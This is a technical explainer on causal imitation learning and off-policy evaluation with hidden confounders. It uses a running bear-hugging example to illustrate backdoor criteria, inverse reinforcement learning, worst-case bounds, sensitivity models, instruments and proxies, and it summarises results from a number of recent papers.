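A sequence of actions needs a stronger criterion. The sequential back-door criterion guarantees that the effect of a plan of several actions is identifiable when the log includes utility, but Kumor and colleagues show that it does not guarantee imitation.

Their counterexample has two hidden fair coins, U₁ and U₂. The expert's first action copies U₁. A recorded variable Z = U₁ ⊕ U₂ then appears, and the second action copies Z. Utility is ¬(A₁ ⊕ A₂ ⊕ U₂). When the expert acts, each coin appears twice in the XOR and cancels, so utility is always 1. The imitator cannot see U₁, so its first action is independent of it. Z alone gives no information about U₂, so the imitator's average utility is 0.5 whatever it does.

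Kumor and colleagues' own criterion, the sequential π-backdoor, checks the actions from last to first. Each check uses a diagram in which the imitator's rules for later actions, each based on the set of variables chosen for that action, replace the expert's. An action passes if some set of variables satisfies the single-action criterion in this diagram, or if the action no longer influences utility now that the imitator makes the later choices.

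The second way of passing means that a good later choice can make an earlier mistake harmless. Suppose the bear expert hears a forecast before each visit and packs honey on 90 per cent of teddy days and 10 per cent of grizzly days. In the forest, the expert hugs whenever there is honey in the backpack, and the honey has no other effect. An imitator that never hears the forecast can only pack at random. If it also hugs whenever it has honey, it averages 0.125. If it instead looks at the bear and hugs teddies and grizzlies as often as the expert did, it averages the expert's 0.425, even though it packed wrongly half the time.

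An analyst considering only the hug could choose either the backpack or the bear as the input, since each satisfies the single-action criterion, but only the bear works for both actions together. Kumor and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a workable combination in polynomial time if one exists, and they prove that if none exists, the expert's performance is not imitable.

They then drew 10,000 random models for each of four diagrams and measured the average gap between the expert's utility and the clone's, in percentage points:

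| Diagram | Inputs chosen by the criterion | The expert's own inputs, where visible | All visible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input does harm | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| One necessary input that the expert did not use directly | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| A later action can compensate for an earlier one | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Not imitable | none exist | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The criterion did best or tied for best wherever it applied, but all the gaps were tiny, even for the diagram that is not imitable. The coin-toss examples, with their loss of 0.5, are worst cases, and a typical random model loses far less. Whether a real task is closer to the average or to the worst case depends on how much the hidden information matters for choosing well.

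### Influences that are sometimes absent

Some influences operate only in certain circumstances. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash, 2023) gives the example of a driver who adjusts to the speed limit on an open road but not in heavy traffic. An imitator that has no data on the speed limit can match this driver in heavy traffic.

An imitator has to succeed in every context to match the expert overall. Suppose that on foggy days the expert cannot tell the bears apart, and that on clear days the bears stay behind glass, where they can't affect anyone. The ordinary diagram must include arrows from the bear to both the action and utility, so it fails the π-backdoor criterion. But only one of these arrows is active on any given day, so an imitator that copies how often the expert hugs in each kind of weather matches the expert.

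Jamshidi and colleagues prove that passing the ordinary test in every context is always necessary, and that it is sufficient if nothing outside the context variables influences them. But twenty yes-or-no context variables have about a million combinations. The ordinary problem requires a single d-separation test, while the problem with contexts is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

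They also combine contexts with surrogates. In a simulation based on a company that sets prices through recessions and expansions, the diagram had no valid π-backdoor set and no surrogate that worked in every context. Their policy averaged 1.358, and the expert averaged 1.367. Two simpler clones averaged 1.194 and 1.193, even though their estimates of the expert's action frequencies were accurate.

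### When an exact match is impossible

Many experts know things that an imitator can only partly infer. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) study how an imitator can come close to matching such an expert. They separate factors that only the expert observes from noise that neither observes. In their example, an airline's pricing expert knows the seasonal demand but not the fluctuating operating costs that also affect the final price. The imitator should try to infer demand without copying the noise from those costs.

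In their model, the recorded action is a_t = π_E(s_t, u_t) + ε_t, where π_E is the expert policy, s_t the recorded state, u_t what only the expert saw, and ε_t the noise. The noise also affects the states, so ordinary cloning mistakes some of it for the expert's reasoning. Shao and colleagues assume that noise from k or more steps ago is unrelated to the current noise. The history h up to that point can then serve as an instrument, because it helps to predict the current state but has no connection with the current noise. They look for a policy π_h that satisfies

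E[a_t − π_h(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0

The target is the expert's average action given the whole history, which is the best prediction available to someone who cannot see u_t.

They prove that over T steps the imitator's total utility falls short of the expert's by at most T²(cεν + 2δ). Here ε is the remaining error in solving the equation, ν grows as the instrument gets weaker, c measures how much the noise can disturb behaviour, and δ measures how much of the expert's private information the history fails to reveal. The bound is loose for long tasks. With 500 steps, each worth between 0 and 1, a δ of only 0.001 makes the bound at least 500, which is the largest shortfall possible.

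In simulations of ticket pricing and walking robots, with 40 demonstrations of 500 steps, the method did better than the alternatives that handled only one kind of hidden factor or neither. Its advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer, and with k = 20 in the ticket example, it did little better than a method that ignored the expert's private information. Users have to supply k or an upper limit on it, and in general they cannot confirm their choice from the data.

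Measurement error raises a similar problem. Correcting a faulty sensor, as in the calculation with growls, normally requires knowing how it responds to each state. Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, replace this knowledge with a second imperfect signal. Their expert acts on the current state s and on an earlier hidden condition. The imitator has a noisy measurement W of that condition, and the previous state Z also carries information about it. If both signals are informative enough, then

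P(A | do(s)) = P(A | Z, s) · P(W | Z, s)⁻¹ · P(W)

where the two factors that involve Z are matrices and the last is a list of probabilities. The formula gives the distribution of actions the expert would choose if something set the current state to s. Their imitator takes the most common of these actions.

They tested it on intensive-care records of vital signs, with simulated treatment decisions. When the measurement process changed between training and use, a clone that relied on the measurements got much worse at predicting the expert's actions, while their policy remained stable. But the expert's most common action need not be a good one, and agreement with the expert doesn't measure how much harm the disagreements do. In a forest with 60 per cent teddies, the bear expert hugs on 58 per cent of visits, so an imitator that cannot see the bear would always hug. If hugging a grizzly had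 a utility of −10 instead of −0.5, the expert would average 0.14 and this imitator −3.4.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) has the longest tasks so far. A simulated ant-like robot or humanoid walks through a maze for up to 1,000 or 2,000 steps. The ant's expert observes which way the robot is facing, but the imitator instead has a compass disturbed by hidden wind. Applying the sequential criterion to the full task would make the list of inputs grow with each action, so Tagor and colleagues apply it to a short stretch and reuse the result as a sliding window. They prove this is valid if hidden influences last no longer than the window and the causal structure stays the same over time.

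Their imitators leave out the compass, or the humanoid's equivalent sensor. Two new methods, Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn, also practise in the simulator, which helps them recover after straying from the expert's route. The percentages of successful runs were:

| Maze | Expert | Cloning with selected inputs | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Best method with all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
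| Ant, medium | 87.6 | 77.9 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 0.0 |
| Ant, large | 55.9 | 39.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 10.4 | 24.7 | 19.1 | 5.4 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

The ant results are striking, but they do not confirm the theory of exact imitation because, as Tagor and colleagues acknowledge, the hidden orientation breaks the condition for it. The failures in the last column also appeared only after the researchers changed the distribution of the hidden disturbances. Before that, imitators that used every input did about as well as the others, and sometimes better. So the experiment mostly shows that imitators using the selected inputs still perform well when the wind changes. In the large humanoid maze, the differences between the best methods are within the margin of error.

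### Inferring utility from choices

All these methods copy the expert and leave the utility unknown. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover it by looking for a utility function that would explain the expert's choices, and then looks for a policy that maximises that function. If the inferred function were right, it could also score policies the expert never followed.

One obstacle is that very different utility functions can explain the same choices. Suppose the agent can stay at home for 0.6 or enter the forest, see the bear and then decide whether to hug it. Compare the true utilities with an alternative set:

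| Step | True utility | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Enter the forest | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hug a teddy | 1 | 0 |
| Run from a teddy | 0 | −1 |
| Hug a grizzly | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Run from a grizzly | 0 | 0 |

The alternative set subtracts 1 from the utility of every outcome that follows meeting a teddy and adds 0.5 on entering the forest. Half the bears are teddies, so the two changes cancel on average. Every policy therefore has the same expected utility under both sets, and no amount of behaviour in this forest can distinguish them. Hugging only teddies has an expected utility of 0.5, blind hugging 0.25 and always running 0.

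This is an example of potential shaping, which assigns each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the utility of moving from s to s′, where γ is the agent's discount factor. If the potential is 0 at the end of a sequence, the additions over the whole sequence cancel except for the potential of the starting state. Each policy's value therefore changes by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

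The ranking can change in a new environment. In the forest with 80 per cent teddies, entering and hugging only teddies is worth 0.8 under the true utility, which is better than staying at home. Under the alternative utilities it is worth 0.5, because the reward for entering still reflects the old mix of bears, so an agent that had inferred those utilities would stay at home.

Watching an expert in both forests removes this error if the expert's utilities are the same in both. Let t and g be the potentials of meeting a teddy and a grizzly. The same amount c for entering must equal 0.5t + 0.5g in the old forest and 0.8t + 0.2g in the new one, so t = g = c. The only change still possible is to move a fixed amount from every encounter to the entrance, which cannot affect a decision as long as each visit involves exactly one bear.

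A more general result needs a model of how the expert makes mistakes. A common one is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β · value), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. If β, γ and the environment's dynamics are known, the utilities that fit a policy π are exactly

u(s, a) = (1/β) · log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

where V can be any function of the state. A second environment with different dynamics adds another set of equations for the same u. If the two differ enough, only an additive constant remains undetermined. A second expert who has the same utility but discounts the future differently can serve the same purpose. A second expert with the same β and γ in the same environment adds nothing, because the two would behave identically.

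All of this depends on how the expert's mistakes are modelled. The bear expert hugs 90 per cent of teddies and 10 per cent of grizzlies. These rates are symmetric, so under Boltzmann rationality hugging a grizzly must be exactly as bad as hugging a teddy is good. If a teddy hug is worth 1, a grizzly hug is worth −1, and blind hugging is worth 0 instead of the true 0.25. If the expert instead makes a mistake on one visit in ten regardless of the stakes, the choices show only that hugging is better than running with teddies and worse with grizzlies, so blind hugging could be good or bad. If the expert usually picked the worse action, the same log would imply the opposite preferences. All three models fit the log perfectly, so more demonstrations of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

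Hidden information adds to the problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that inverse reinforcement learning, like cloning, normally assumes that the imitator sees what the expert saw. If the log omits the bear, the expert seems to hug half the time for no reason, and the fitted Boltzmann model assigns hugging and running the same utility.

Outside knowledge about utility can replace some of these assumptions. In Bareinboim and colleagues' earlier example, utility was α times the distance between two cars, so knowing only that α is positive would be enough to rank any policies whose effects on the distance are identifiable. Bareinboim and colleagues use this kind of partial knowledge about the form of the utility function to extend the graphical condition for imitation to policies that consistently do at least as well as the expert.

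### The value of a third policy

Without such knowledge, a guarantee that the imitator matches the expert says nothing about the value of any other policy. Suppose that the imitator can see the bear and that the log records everything except utility. The true utilities fit this log, and so do the same utilities with their signs reversed:

| Policy | True utilities | Signs reversed |
|---|---|---|
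| Expert | 0.425 | −0.425 |
| Clone | 0.425 | −0.425 |
| Hug only teddies | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Always hug | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The clone matches the expert in both columns. Hugging only teddies is the best policy in one column and the worst in the other.

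## What can be said when the data do not fix the answer?

Even a log that records utility may not determine the value of a new policy. The expert may never have taken the policy's actions in the relevant circumstances, which violates positivity, or may have taken them because of information that the log omits. In the clinic's log, positivity fails if ages are included, and age is a hidden confounder if they are not.

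### Actions that a good expert avoids

Suppose the forest log records the bear. The value of hugging blindly depends on how bad it is to hug a grizzly, and only the expert's mistakes reveal that. A better expert makes fewer of them:

| Expert | Teddies hugged | Grizzlies hugged | Expert's average utility | Grizzly hugs in 1,000 visits | Mean squared weight for blind hugging | Effective sample size |
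|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less skilled | 60% | 20% | 0.25 | 100 | 3.3 | 300 |
| Usual | 90% | 10% | 0.425 | 50 | 5.6 | 180 |
| Nearly perfect | 99% | 1% | 0.4925 | 5 | 50.5 | 20 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 0 | undefined | none |

Importance weighting gives rare hugs large weights, and the mean squared weight measures how uneven the weights are. The number of visits divided by the mean squared weight is the effective sample size, which is roughly how many visits by a blind hugger would be equally informative. A thousand visits by the nearly perfect expert have an effective sample size of about twenty.

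In the perfect expert's log, hugging a teddy still earns 1. If we also know that every hug earns between −0.5 and 1, blind hugging must be worth between 0.25 and 1. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) generalizes this method. It uses the log wherever the expert sometimes took the target policy's action, and fills in the lowest and then the highest possible utility everywhere else. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) applies the method to rules for matching reviewers with papers. Reviewers rate their own expertise on a fixed scale, so the ends of the scale bound the ratings for pairings that the old rule never produced.

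Knowledge of the subject can narrow such a range. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) discusses the assumption that more of a treatment never does harm. If this holds, the recovery rate on the longest course of a drug that doctors have tried is a lower limit on the rate for any longer course.

The weights must use everything the expert acted on, including information that the new agent will not have. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) studies logs that contain such information, such as socioeconomic data about patients that the law forbids a deployed system to use. Deleting those columns before training can make the estimate wrong. In the forest example, deleting the bear column would change the estimate from the correct 0.25 back to 0.85. Keeping the column also lets developers calculate what a sensor would be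 worth. An agent that is already in the forest can get 0.5 if it can tell which bear it has met and 0.25 if it can't, so a sensor that identifies the bear would be worth 0.25 per visit.

### Why long sequences make it worse

Because weights multiply over a sequence, even mild disagreement with the expert compounds. Suppose the expert picks the target policy's action with probability 0.9 at each of 50 steps. Only 0.9⁵⁰ of the demonstrations, about one in 194, match the target policy throughout. These have a weight of about 194 and the rest have a weight of 0, so the mean squared weight is 194² ÷ 194 = 194. Ten thousand demonstrations are then about as informative as 52 runs of the target policy. With 100 steps, the mean squared weight is about 38,000.

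A few large differences between a policy and the expert can raise the mean squared weight as much as many small ones. If a policy copies the expert's probabilities except at two steps, where it always takes an action that the expert takes 1 per cent of the time, the mean squared weight is 100 × 100 = 10,000.

Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues prove an upper limit on a learned policy's shortfall, and this limit grows in the same way. If the expert takes every action at least 10 per cent of the time, each extra step multiplies the largest term in the limit by up to ten. This is a worst case, but Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues encountered the difficulty after only about ten steps in simulated medical tasks (*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, 2020).

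These products depend on the whole history. If the recorded state contains everything that matters for the future, an analyst can join pieces of different records. The log then has to cover each state and action the target policy would produce, but not whole sequences of them.

### Pessimistic learning

An agent that maximises estimated utility tends to choose actions whose utility it has overestimated, and where data are scarce nothing corrects the error. Pessimistic learning replaces the estimate for each policy π with a lower limit L(π), which is further below the estimate when the log says less about what π would do. The agent follows the policy π̂ with the highest limit. If V is the true expected utility and all the limits hold, then for any other policy π

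V(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π)

The chosen policy therefore falls short of π by at most V(π) − L(π). This gap is small if the log covers π well, even if it covers everything else badly. The log always covers the expert's own policy, so with enough data a pessimistic agent should do about as well as the expert or better.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes coverage with a concentrability coefficient, which is large when the target policy often reaches situations that are rare in the log. Pessimistic methods need an amount of data that grows as a power of this coefficient. If the coefficient is infinite, reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

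A pessimistic agent can also miss improvements that carry no risk. In the clinic with ages recorded, everyone aged 0.3 to 0.8 received treatment 1 and nobody recovered. If only recovery counts, treatment 0 cannot do worse for them, and it would cure a hundred. But the lower limit on recovery under treatment 0 is also zero, so a pessimistic agent has no reason to switch. If even one patient in that group had recovered on treatment 1, the agent would have a reason to stay with it.

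This kind of pessimism also does not protect against hidden information. In the forest log without the bear, 500 hugs average 0.85 with a standard error of 0.02. An agent that penalizes only scarce data will therefore apply little penalty to hugging, and will leave home to hug.

### World models trained on experts

Many agents plan with a world model, which predicts how a scene will change in response to a supplied action. If the training data come from an expert, the model can predict them without learning what actions do. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, give a short proof. Let T(z, a) be the true next state after action a in state z, and suppose the expert always takes the action π_E(z). Then the predictor

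T̂(z, a) = T(z, π_E(z))

makes no errors on the expert's data even though it ignores a. Trained on the perfect bear expert, such a model would predict a utility of 1 with any teddy and 0 with any grizzly. It would value always hugging and always running at 0.5 each, when they are really worth 0.25 and 0.

To see how far real models go in this direction, the researchers trained several on four standard tasks and tested them on eight variants with new goals. Every position and every action in the variants fell within the range of the training data, but many combinations of them were rare there. In the original Push-T task, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. In Avoid-T it has to reach a corner without touching the block, and in Stack-T it has to leave the block on the target but turned the other way. A planner used each model to search for actions that would reach the goal,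 with these success rates in per cent:

| Model | Push-T (trained on this) | Avoid-T | Stack-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 84.7 | 27.3 | 46.0 |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 84.7 | 85.3 | 32.0 |
| DINO-WM | 74.0 | 11.3 | 40.7 |
| DriftWorld | 43.3 | 0.0 | 19.3 |
| Predictor given the true positions | 92.7 | 100.0 | 70.7 |

The first four models work from images. Ignoring actions cannot be the main reason for their failures on Avoid-T, because the predictor in the last row, trained on the same demonstrations, succeeded every time without having to interpret images. Stack-T is better evidence of a failure to learn what actions do. Even when given the true positions, three types of predictor made errors 70 to 476 times as large on Stack-T as on Push-T, compared with about 1.2 to 1.3 times as large on Avoid-T. Moving through empty space works the same way wherever the block is, so a model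 can reuse what it has learned. But the effect of a push depends on exactly where the agent touches the block, and the expert touched it only in ways that served the original goal.

Nam and colleagues also tested the suspected shortcut directly. They held the state fixed, gave one of the models different actions and measured how much its internal prediction changed. It changed less in the regions where the expert's behaviour was most predictable, for example far from the block, where the expert nearly always moves towards it. The model may therefore have responded too little to actions in some places, but it did not ignore them altogether. The researchers add that a weaker response is not necessarily wrong.

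### Worst-case bounds

If the log omits the bear, there are plenty of hugs in it, but they are the wrong sample. We can still split the value of a blind hug according to what the expert did:

E[Y | do(hug)] = P(hug) · E[Y | hug] + P(run) · E[Y_hug | run]

Y_hug is the utility that a visit would have had with a hug. The log supplies everything except the last factor, which is the average utility of hugging the bears that the expert ran from. It must lie between −0.5 and 1, so the value of a blind hug lies between

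0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.175 and 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.925

These bounds require no assumption about how the expert chose. The economist Charles Manski introduced them to causal inference in 1990, and *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) derives them the same way for outcomes of 0 or 1. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran had used the idea in 1953 for surveys with missing answers but gave it up because the ranges were so wide.

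The range contains both the true value of 0.25 and the 0.6 for staying at home, so we cannot tell from the log whether to go out and hug. More visits would not narrow the range, because its width is the probability that the expert did something else multiplied by the difference between the best and worst possible utilities.

We can, however, conclude from the log that always running is worse than staying at home. Recorded escapes all earned 0, so always running is worth at most 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is less than staying at home is worth. We can make this comparison because we know the value of staying at home exactly. When every logged case used one of two actions and both values are uncertain, the range for the difference between their values is as wide as the whole utility scale and always includes zero. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* concludes that the data alone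 cannot show which of the two is better, and recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each narrows the range.

One extra fact can be enough to fix the answer. In the game with the prize and the frog, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize, so the probability of finding the prize by opening a given box is between 0.5 and 1. The true value is 0.5, but it would be 1 if the stagehand put the prize wherever the expert reached. If we know that exactly one box holds the prize before anyone chooses, the probabilities for the two boxes must add up to 1. Since neither can be below 0.5, both are exactly 0.5.

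For a fixed sequence of actions, *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023) keeps the recorded outcome if the expert took the whole sequence. Otherwise, it substitutes the worst possible outcome to get a lower bound and the best possible outcome to get an upper bound. These bounds hold under any amount of hidden confounding, but they quickly become too wide to be useful as the sequence gets longer. If the expert matches the sequence with probability 0.9 at each of 50 steps, the bounds span 99.5 per cent of the utility scale.

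Wide bounds can still save an agent time if it can experiment, as in Park and Lee's bandit algorithm. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Transfer Learning in Multi-Armed Bandit*, simulated an agent choosing repeatedly between two slot machines that paid out with probabilities 0.66 and 0.36. Bounds from another agent's confounded log placed the first probability between 0.03 and 0.76 and the second between 0.21 and 0.51. These ranges overlap, so they do not identify the better machine, but the agent could abandon the second machine as soon as the first looked better than 0.51. Over 5,000 pulls, the agent lost 0.47 in total compared with always using the better machine. An agent without the log lost 17.97. A third agent treated the log's averages as the machines' true values and lost 1,499.70, which is the loss from choosing the worse machine almost every time.

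### Limiting the influence of the hidden factor

Worst-case bounds allow for an expert whose hidden information decides every choice. A sensitivity model assumes that its influence is limited. In the marginal sensitivity model, which Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) use in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, a parameter Λ limits how far the hidden factor u can shift the odds of an action:

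1/Λ ≤ (odds of the action given z and u) / (odds of the action given z alone) ≤ Λ

If Λ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. When the forest log omits the type of bear, the odds of a hug are 1 to 1. Knowing the type changes the odds to 9 to 1 for a teddy and 1 to 9 for a grizzly, so the true Λ is 9.

To find the lowest value of blind hugging that a given Λ allows, we make bad outcomes as common as possible among the bears that the expert ran from. A tenth of recorded hugs went badly, so the share among those bears is at most Λ/10. This gives a lower limit of 0.925 − 0.075Λ for Λ up to 9, and similar reasoning gives an upper limit of 0.925 − 0.075/Λ:

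| Λ | Most and least that the expert could favour hugging | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% and 50% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 67% and 33% | 0.775 | 0.888 |
| 4 | 80% and 20% | 0.625 | 0.906 |
| 9 | 90% and 10% | 0.25 | 0.917 |
| no limit | 100% and 0% | 0.175 | 0.925 |

The lower limit drops below 0.6 when Λ exceeds 4.33. So leaving home to hug looks right unless the expert could tell the bears apart well enough to hug one kind more than 81 per cent of the time. Someone who knows the expert might be able to judge that without knowing anything about the bears.

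Λ cannot be estimated from the log, so the analyst has to choose it. Jin and colleagues suggest deleting each recorded variable in turn, seeing how much the estimated odds change, and assuming that the hidden factor matters about as much. This can fail badly if nobody recorded the expert's most important information. If the weather were the only recorded influence and changed the odds of a hug by a factor of 2, the method would give Λ = 2 and a lower limit of 0.775, more than three times the true value.

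Jin and colleagues consider two rules for choosing a policy when each action's outcome is known only within limits. One maximises the lowest possible average outcome. The other is more cautious and maximises the smallest possible improvement over treating nobody, so it treats a person only if the lower limit with treatment is above the upper limit without it. In simulations with a true Λ of about 4.5, a standard method that assumed no hidden confounding treated 95 per cent of people. The cautious rule did better than the first rule when the assumed Λ was too small, and worse when it was too large.

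The researchers also applied their rules to two American programmes. For job training, the standard method would enrol almost everyone, while their rules selected people with more education but lower previous earnings. For Head Start, a preschool programme, the standard method would enrol nobody, while their rules favoured children from poorer families with less educated mothers. Allowing for hidden confounding can therefore change a recommendation a great deal, but these results do not show that the new recommendations are better, because nobody knows how the same people would have fared under them.

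### Hidden factors over many steps

Small influences add up when the same hidden factor affects every decision. Namkoong and colleagues illustrate this with an unrecorded fair coin that sets the utility to 1 or 0, regardless of the actions taken. The coin also slightly affects the expert's choices. Their parameter Γ compares the odds of an action under any two values of the hidden factor, so it is on a different scale from Λ (the bear expert's Γ is 81). With Γ = 1.5, the expert chooses action 1 about 55 per cent of the time after heads and 45 per cent after tails.

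Among records where the expert chose action 1 at all T steps, the odds of heads are Γ^(T/2) to 1. For ten steps the odds are 7.6 to 1, so importance weighting gives an estimated utility of 0.88 for always choosing action 1. For twenty steps the estimate is 0.98. The true value is 0.5 in both cases, and unlimited data would not correct the error.

More can be said if hidden information affects only one decision. In the simulated treatment of sepsis by Namkoong and colleagues, unrecorded illnesses influence whether doctors give antibiotics on arrival, and the doctors then follow a protocol based on recorded measurements. The researchers generated data with Γ = 5 and tested whether a policy that starts with antibiotics is better than one that does not. Using a simple bound, which multiplies or divides the weighted utilities by Γ, they could tell only if they allowed for a Γ of no more than 1.75.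 Their own bound requires the possible outcomes to be consistent with the rest of the data, and with it they could tell for values up to 5.6.

Other methods differ in how long they assume the hidden factor lasts. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2022) derives bounds for a limited number of steps, assuming that the factor is redrawn at random at each step. Past actions then reveal nothing about the current factor, so the snowballing effect in the coin example cannot occur. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) bounds the long-run value of a policy in tasks that never end. Its estimates approach the tightest possible bounds as data accumulate, but computing them is a hard optimisation problem that is solved only approximately. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation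 via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) assumes that the factor stays fixed throughout a sequence, as a patient's genes would, and examines what another policy would have achieved in a particular recorded case.

### Instruments

Sometimes an instrument can take the place of a guess about Λ. It changes the action without directly changing the outcome, as Rawat (2026) puts it in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. Suppose a ranger tosses a coin before each visit and, if it lands heads, dares the expert to hug whatever turns up. After a dare, the expert hugs every teddy and 60 per cent of grizzlies. The log records the coin but not the bear:

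| Coin | Visits with a hug | Average utility per visit | Worst-case bounds for blind hugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails, no dare | 50% | 0.425 | 0.175 to 0.925 |
| Heads, dare | 80% | 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.55 |

The coin is unrelated to the bear, so a blind hug has the same value whichever way the coin lands, and both ranges must contain that value. *Post-Selection Inference for Partially Identified Parameters* (2024) gives the general formula, which uses the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. Here the resulting range is 0.25 to 0.55. Hugging blindly is therefore worse than staying at home, although we still don't know the exact value of a blind hug.

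The range shrinks to a point if some value of the instrument makes the action certain. If the expert accepted every dare, the bears hugged after heads would be a random sample of bears, and those hugs would average 0.25.

Researchers also often calculate a point answer from a weaker instrument by dividing its effect on utility by its effect on the action. The dare lowers average utility by 0.075 and raises the rate of hugging by 0.3, which gives −0.25. This is the average value of hugging instead of running only for the visits in which the dare changed the expert's action, and five out of six of those involved a grizzly. For a randomly chosen bear, the value is +0.25. Jin and colleagues explain that a yes-or-no instrument usually identifies effects only for compliers, the cases in which it changes the action, and that nobody can pick out the compliers in a new population.

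Each use of an instrument needs its own assumptions:

- The instrument must be unrelated to the hidden factor. This would fail if the ranger issued dares only after spotting a teddy.
- It must affect utility only through the action. If shouting the dare annoyed the bears, hugs after heads would be worse than other hugs.
- To read the ratio as an effect on compliers, we must also assume that a dare never puts off someone who would otherwise have hugged.

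In the job-training study, a lottery decided who was eligible, but about 23 per cent of people did not comply with their assignment. Jin and colleagues used the bounds from this lottery to choose Λ, taking the smallest value that made their own lower bounds no higher than the lottery's for 80 per cent of applicants. This value was 2.5 for the cautious rule and 4.5 for the other.

*Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) trains policies on bounds derived from an instrumental variable. In simulations without hidden confounding, standard methods chose the best treatment for about 78 to 93 per cent of people. Their performance fell rapidly as confounding grew, while the policies trained on bounds stayed close to the best performance the bounds allowed. That best possible performance also declined gradually, because stronger confounding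 widened the bounds.

### Proxies

Using growls as a proxy for the type of bear required knowing how often each type growls. With a second proxy, we don't need to know this.

Suppose the log also records whether there were large paw prints on the path. The 500 hugs then divide as follows:

| Paw prints | Hugs | Hugs with a growl | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 120 | 37.5% | 0.625 |
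| None | 380 | 23.7% | 0.921 |

Hugs near large prints more often involve a grizzly, which increases growling and lowers utility. With only two kinds of bear, the growl rate and the average utility each change in proportion to the share of grizzlies, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line. Each additional percentage point of growls goes with a fall in utility of about 0.0214. The microphones picked up a growl on 55 per cent of all 1,000 visits. If we extend the line from 37.5 to 55 per cent, the utility falls from 0.625 to 0.25, which is the value of a blind hug.

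We did not need to know how often grizzlies growl or leave prints, but we made other assumptions. The prints must be unrelated to growling, to the expert's choice and to utility, except through the type of bear. The growl must come before the action, because a hug might provoke a growl. Growls and prints must each occur at different rates for different kinds of bear, and each proxy must have at least as many possible values as there are kinds. If the forest also contained polar bears, a yes-or-no growl would not be enough, and the straight line could give a wrong answer.

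The calculation is also sensitive to chance. With 120 hugs near large prints, the standard error of their growl rate is 4.4 percentage points, while the difference between the two groups is 13.8. This error shrinks as the log grows, unlike the width of a worst-case range. There is less evidence on how such methods perform in practice. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that a method that adjusts for proxies earned 65 per cent more reward under confounding, but they had designed the test environments to contain confounding.

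## Does imitation teach an agent what its other actions would do?

Bounds, instruments and proxies help an analyst estimate the effects of actions from the expert's records. The trained agent may have learned more or less about those effects than the analyst can calculate. Neural networks generalise in ways that no causal diagram describes, so an agent might act well in situations its data did not cover. But behaviour cloning trains an agent only to predict the expert's actions, which it may do without learning what any action causes.

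### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent that does well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it. They measure performance by regret, which is how far the agent's expected utility falls below the best possible. The changes are local interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention alters a variable without reference to any other, for example by fixing it or adding a constant. The agent is told what has changed and must act well immediately, without retraining.

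The theorem has three main premises:

- The agent has low regret under every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables.
- Its action does not influence any other variable that utility depends on.
- No single policy is best in every environment.

If regret is zero, the agent's policies determine the causal diagram and the probabilities of all variables that influence utility, including those the agent cannot see. This holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as an environment where a variable changes how much utility varies but never its average. If regret is small but nonzero, the policies determine an approximate model, with errors roughly proportional to the regret, and may not reveal weak influences. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough for low regret.

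The proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent switches actions. Suppose an agent can either stay at home, for a utility of 0.6, or hug whatever bear it meets in a forest. An observer knows the utilities but not the proportion g of grizzlies. The observer tells the agent that it will meet one of the forest's usual bears with probability q, and that otherwise a ranger will make sure it meets a teddy. Hugging without knowing the type of bear is then worth 1 − 1.5gq. The agent should hug at q = 0, stay at home at q = 1, and switch where 1 − 1.5gq = 0.6, which is at q = 0.267/g. If it switches at q = 0.533, the observer can conclude that half the bears are grizzlies.

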